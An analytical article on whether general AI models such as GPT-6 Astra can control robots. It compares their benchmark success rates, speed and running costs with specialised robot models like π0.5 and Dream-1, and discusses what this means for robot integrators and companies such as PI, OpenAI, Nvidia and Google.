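OpenAI released its general model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week, an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) ("Is the OpenAI of robotics OpenAI itself?"). Earlier general models could generate an instruction such as "fetch a rag", but other software had to turn it into movement. Astra can choose the gripper's positions itself, as Williams explains. Conventional software then works out the joint angles, as it does for Dream-1.

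Astra is much better at rough movements than at exact ones. RoboCurve, a startup that runs independent robot tests, gave it 20 attempts at each of two tasks. Astra put a block into a bowl 19 times, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found a similar pattern on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. Across 2,100 attempts, Astra had the highest average success rate among the 43 entries. The table compares Astra with the best specialised model, DM0.5.

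| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 won three of the five categories, and Astra came first overall only because of its large lead in the other two. Astra's strengths suit a customer who keeps giving the robot new tasks, but the jam factory needs one task done accurately thousands of times.

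General models are improving quickly at precise work, though. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of outscoring a given rival on them rose 21-fold. The newest general models do much better than their coding ability would predict, and Playground suggests that AI companies may have begun training them specifically for robots.

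### What the Nvidia and Toloka tests compared

The best-known result for general models comes from *Astranomy*, an October study by the Nvidia researchers Yang, Khetan and Zhang. An agent running Astra handled objects in RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, and succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the highest-ranked specialised model, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). The agent worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Astra scored 66.3% when it generated the movements directly, so a little over a third of the agent's lead came from the software around the model.

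The 51.0% is a poor guide to what the jam-factory integrator would get from PI. The study used no real robots, and RoboLab tests one model on many different tasks, whereas PI's customers normally fine-tune a model for one job.

Astra's main weakness in the study was speed. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, reports that each call took about 285 times as long as a call to π0.5. π0.5 took 76 milliseconds in PI's own experiments, and 285 times that is about 22 seconds. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) ("The Astra shockwave and robotics' 50 days") gives a similar figure, 18.56 seconds for one calculation. It adds that a robot loading parts on a BMW production line has 37 seconds for each cycle, so Astra couldn't finish two calculations in one cycle.

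Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes 20 fixed scenes, each with three objects and two containers, in which the robot had to put a named object into the correct container. Astra succeeded in 90% of the scenes when it chose the movements itself from camera images. A classical control stack, with separate programs for finding objects and planning the arm's path, succeeded in 30%.

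Astra had also written the classical stack, so Toloka compared two ways of using the same general model and did not test a specialised robot model. The gap between 18 successes and six is too large to be due to chance. But after only 20 attempts, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and the difference between those rates would matter a great deal to a factory.

Toloka also tested Astra with less freedom, giving it a text description of each scene and a choice of ready-made movements. Astra succeeded in only 25% of these scenes, even though they were easier, with one object and one container.

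### What a general model costs to run

Each of Toloka's attempts cost about $5. A worker who earns $25 an hour and packs 150 items an hour costs 17 cents per item, so Astra was about 30 times as expensive as a person. At the same speed, the Dream API would cost two cents per item.

General models cost even more on hard tasks. Playground reports that the best one completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. With failed attempts included, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or about three minutes and $12 per attempt.

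Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best model will complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter, at about $46 each. Both projections assume that an attempt costs the same as it does today. A person who could do the task in three minutes would cost only $1.25, so computing would also have to become about ten times cheaper for the model to compete on price, even at the faster pace.

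A specialised model can be much cheaper than a general one. 吕 reports that in the evaluation Dream Labs published, an attempt with Dream-1 costs about a sixteenth as much as one with Google's general model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dream-1 scored 59% on average, so even if Gemini had scored 100%, it would have cost more than nine times as much per point. RoboCurve was one of the outside testers and used tasks such as standing three bottles upright, but Dream Labs published the results and had an obvious interest in them.

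New specialised services are still appearing. *LEASH* notes that after Dream Labs' launch, the company PokeBot released RoboAPI, which controls one-armed robots it has not been trained on.

For now, a general model is most useful for jobs that a robot does once or rarely, where recording demonstrations would take more effort than a few slow attempts. An integrator could also use it to check whether a robot can do a job at all before recording any demonstrations.

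### Why OpenAI broke up its robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to a division under the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said it wanted to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, but then found that Astra and other general models could control robots directly.

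Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". In this view, controlling a robot is one more use for a general model, like writing software or doing legal work.

The reorganisation is stronger evidence of what OpenAI believes than of whether it is right. OpenAI also had financial reasons to simplify. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it may go public in early 2027. It had spent heavily on robot data. Early in 2026, about 100 people worked in shifts at its data-collection laboratory in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) ("OpenAI suddenly disbands its robotics team").

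Investors have started to ask whether general models could replace the models that robotics startups build themselves. 数智前线 reports that funding for robot-AI companies fell in September, although the market was already cooling. A month later, PI was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, so some investors evidently still expect specialised models to be valuable.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has pointed out that robotics companies have an advantage over general models because they collect data on the particular factory floors where they work. General datasets can't reproduce this data, according to the summary of his point in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026). In the jam factory, for example, the recordings might show how wet jars slip in the gripper, or what happens when a label sticks to it.

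That data protects whoever controls it from competition, and that may not be PI. An integrator that keeps its recordings could also give them to a general model as examples.

If OpenAI sells integrators a general model that controls robots well, the newsletter's thesis still holds, but with a different provider. Integrators would do much the same work on site but spend less time recording demonstrations. The thesis would be harder to defend if OpenAI kept its best robot skills for itself. OpenAI is developing a humanoid and plans to show it in 2027, which would make it a vertically integrated company. Robot makers might then hesitate to rent a model from a competitor, and PI, which builds no robots, would win them as customers more easily.

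### Using both kinds of model

An integrator may be able to combine a general model with a specialised one instead of choosing between them. The robotics company Galbot has the specialised model π0.5 propose each action chunk, which Astra then accepts or corrects. 数智前线 reports that this kind of check raised success from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no new data or training. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) describes another combination of Astra and π0.5 that reached 48% on part of RoboDojo.

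These success rates are too low for a factory, and checking every chunk would be slow. Using the general model only when something goes wrong would be more practical. For example, the specialised model could pack jars, and the general one could work out what to do when a jar falls under the conveyor.

Using a general model isn't yet cheaper than asking a person. A remote worker who needs a minute to fix a failure costs about 42 cents, while one of Toloka's attempts with Astra cost $5. That price would have to fall to a twelfth of its current level for the model to save money, unless no worker was available, such as on a night shift.

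Combining the models would make PI's model more useful without any effort from PI. But the integrator would be paying two providers, and if the general model did most of the difficult reasoning, PI would be supplying the easier part, which customers could more readily replace with a free model.

### Having a general model write the program

A general model can also help engineers build a robot's software without controlling the robot itself. One engineer built Toloka's classical stack in a couple of evenings with Astra's help. Toropov estimates that the same work would once have taken several engineers several months. The program used SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images, to find objects. It also built a 3D picture of the scene and planned the arm's path.

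The program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. It almost always failed with oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because nobody had written rules for them. Integrators face the same problem with any conventional program, though a jam factory with six kinds of jar has fewer unusual cases than a laboratory test with mixed objects.

Other researchers let the general model find and fix these faults. Lorica reports that the roboticist Ken Goldberg and his colleagues call this approach agentic robotics. In their system, Graph-as-Policy, coding agents connect ready-made modules for seeing, gripping and planning into a program, then test it in simulation. When a test fails, the agents change only the module at fault. On one benchmark, the resulting program performed nearly as well as one that robotics experts had built.

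In another of Goldberg's experiments, a general model used a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar to build a simulation of the task. Agents then used the simulation to improve the robot's program. In one trial, the real robot pushed the bar over because the model could not reliably estimate the bar's weight from the video.

Nvidia has released a similar system, ASPIRE, as open source. Its agent runs a program and, if it fails, checks whether the camera, the grip or the planned path was at fault, then rewrites the code. It saves successful solutions for later tasks. With Astra, ASPIRE completed 99% of the 80 tasks in the LIBERO-Pro benchmark, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) ("Nvidia open-sources a robot harness").

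The most relevant evidence for an integrator comes from Ambi Robotics, whose robots sort parcels. Lorica reports that its agents analysed 500 production events and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. Ambi tested them on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower. The third added 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its American fleet. An integrator using this method therefore still needs real robots for testing, but it can try many more ideas than its engineers could develop by hand.

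How much this saves depends on whether the general model is needed while the robot works. The agent in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) acts only by writing Python code, but it can call Astra up to 100 times per attempt, which takes time and money for every jar. If Astra instead writes the whole program in advance, the program can run on a computer in the factory without an hourly fee or an internet connection.

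Suppose such a program saves the integrator the Dream API's $3 an hour but makes more mistakes than the rented model. At 150 items an hour, each extra percentage point of failures costs 63 cents an hour in labour, so the program is cheaper as long as its success rate is within about five points of the rented model's. At 1,200 items an hour, it has to be within 0.6 points.

A program also has advantages that don't appear in this calculation. Engineers and safety authorities can read its code, and the integrator can keep using it after the AI company withdraws the model that wrote it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests a similar approach with a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. The notes and code contain what the model learned, and a customer could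 pass them to another provider's model.

This possibility weakens the newsletter's thesis more than a general model that controls the arm would. The integrator would pay an AI company for help with engineering, as it might pay for design software, but would not rent a robot's intelligence by the hour. Integrators could do very well. The method best suits jobs with familiar objects and limited variation, which include many of the factory jobs PI might otherwise serve. PI would probably face less of this competition in folding laundry, because it is hard to write rules for handling cloth.

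### What a hosted service adds to a free model

Some of PI's free competition comes from its own models, π0 and π0.5, which are free to download and which other companies can improve. Multiverse Computing has shrunk π0.5 by 60%, so that it runs on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The original model ran out of memory there, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse says its versions score higher than π0.5 on three public benchmarks, including MolmoSpaces, where the score rose from 20.5% to 30.8%.

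Removing 60% of a model would normally make it slightly worse, so the improvement probably came from further training. A score of 30.8% is still low, but an integrator with one robot at each of 20 sites could put one of these small computers in every robot, fine-tune the model for the job, and run it without an API fee or a network connection.

Runway, known for AI video, has its own free competing model, Praxis-1. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) announced the world action model in September and promised to publish its weights on release. The model was out by 14 November, when Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026) listed a Runway page titled "Praxis-1 is now available" among its sources.

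Ultra, the order-packing company that also works with PI, was an early tester of Praxis-1. Apparently, even a company that works closely with one provider can try another's model on its robots.

Runway's approach could also reduce the value of PI's data. Runway pretrained one model on ordinary web video and another on video from remotely operated robots, then fine-tuned both to put objects in a certain place. The average error was 16.1 centimetres with web video and 16.0 with robot video. If that holds more widely, companies with plenty of video could catch up without thousands of hours of robot recordings. However, an error of 16 centimetres would leave many jars outside the box, so the result is stronger evidence that web video is a useful starting point than that it can produce an accurate model.

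A hosted service spares customers the work of training and running a model, and can also give them a larger and newer one. PI currently offers its newest model only to paying customers, so users of free models stay somewhat behind.

The value of a newer model depends on the job. If PI's latest model succeeds one percentage point more often than a fine-tuned π0.5, the savings on a slow line would cover only 63 cents of a $3 hourly fee. The customer would pay the rest mainly for convenience.

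The convenience of an API can be worth a lot to a small company. Suppose an API costs $3 an hour per robot, while a downloaded model costs $1 an hour per robot to run and needs one engineer, at $250,000 a year, to look after it. An integrator would need about 31 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, for the downloaded model to break even with the API. Most of today's customers have fewer. But coding agents are taking over more of the routine work of preparing data and running training, so the engineer could soon look after the model in half their time, which would lower the break-even point to about 16 robots.

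Open weights therefore only slightly weaken the forecast that model-making and deployment will separate. They limit what a provider can charge, and PI has to keep improving its model to charge anything.

### Nvidia and Google

Nvidia can afford to give robot models away because it sells the chips they run on. In November it introduced GR00T 2, a world action model, along with new simulation software and benchmarks (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). It also offers Cosmos 3, an open model that it says can predict how a scene will change and generate a robot's actions.

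Parekh (2026) notes in *Physical AI w/ Nvidia’s Long Game in Robots, Cars & More*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Nvidia already earns about $10 billion a year from robots, cars and drones. That is about 3% of its revenue. A free model can pay for itself by helping Nvidia sell more chips.

A robot maker that builds Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer into its machine could use GR00T 2 at no extra charge and test it in Nvidia's simulator. PI would then have to persuade that company to pay $12,000 a year per robot for a better model. Nvidia doesn't require customers to use its own model, however. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots* reports that the open-source humanoid Reachy 2 can run any VLA on a Jetson Thor. Nvidia has also invested in Generalist, so it can profit whether customers choose its own model or Generalist's.

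Google sells cloud computing, designs its own AI chips and develops both Gemini, its general model, and Gemini Robotics, its model for robots. It could sell the two models together, with Gemini planning the work and Gemini Robotics moving the arm, and include storage and training on the same bill. A company that already keeps its data in Google's cloud might find that easier than signing a separate contract with PI.

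A bundle is less attractive if one part of it is poor. On a fast packing line, raising the success rate by one percentage point can be worth more than Dream Labs' whole fee. A measurably better success rate is therefore PI's best defence against the large platforms, and also its defence against free models.

Nvidia's and Google's bundles are consistent with the newsletter's argument, because both companies would be supplying models for others to deploy. But robot makers would depend on one supplier for more parts of the robot, which would make it harder to switch to another.

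### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers of general models, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also moving into robotics. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Financial Times report that they are competing with Google DeepMind to build the "brain" for humanoid robots. According to 数智前线, DeepSeek has reportedly led an investment in Winverse AI, a startup founded by the former Tencent scientist Hu Han.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested general models on RoboDojo in September. DeepSeek's Flash model succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 22.5% for Astra, although Flash had only ten attempts at each task. But OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% in the same test, so a company can go from near zero to first place with one new model.

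Both companies have published the weights of their language models. If they do the same with robot models, they could serve the Chinese factories that PI's hosted service can't, because those factories won't let recordings leave their premises. Integrators there could build on a capable model at little cost, and the market would divide much as the newsletter expects. The companies that trained the models might earn very little from them.
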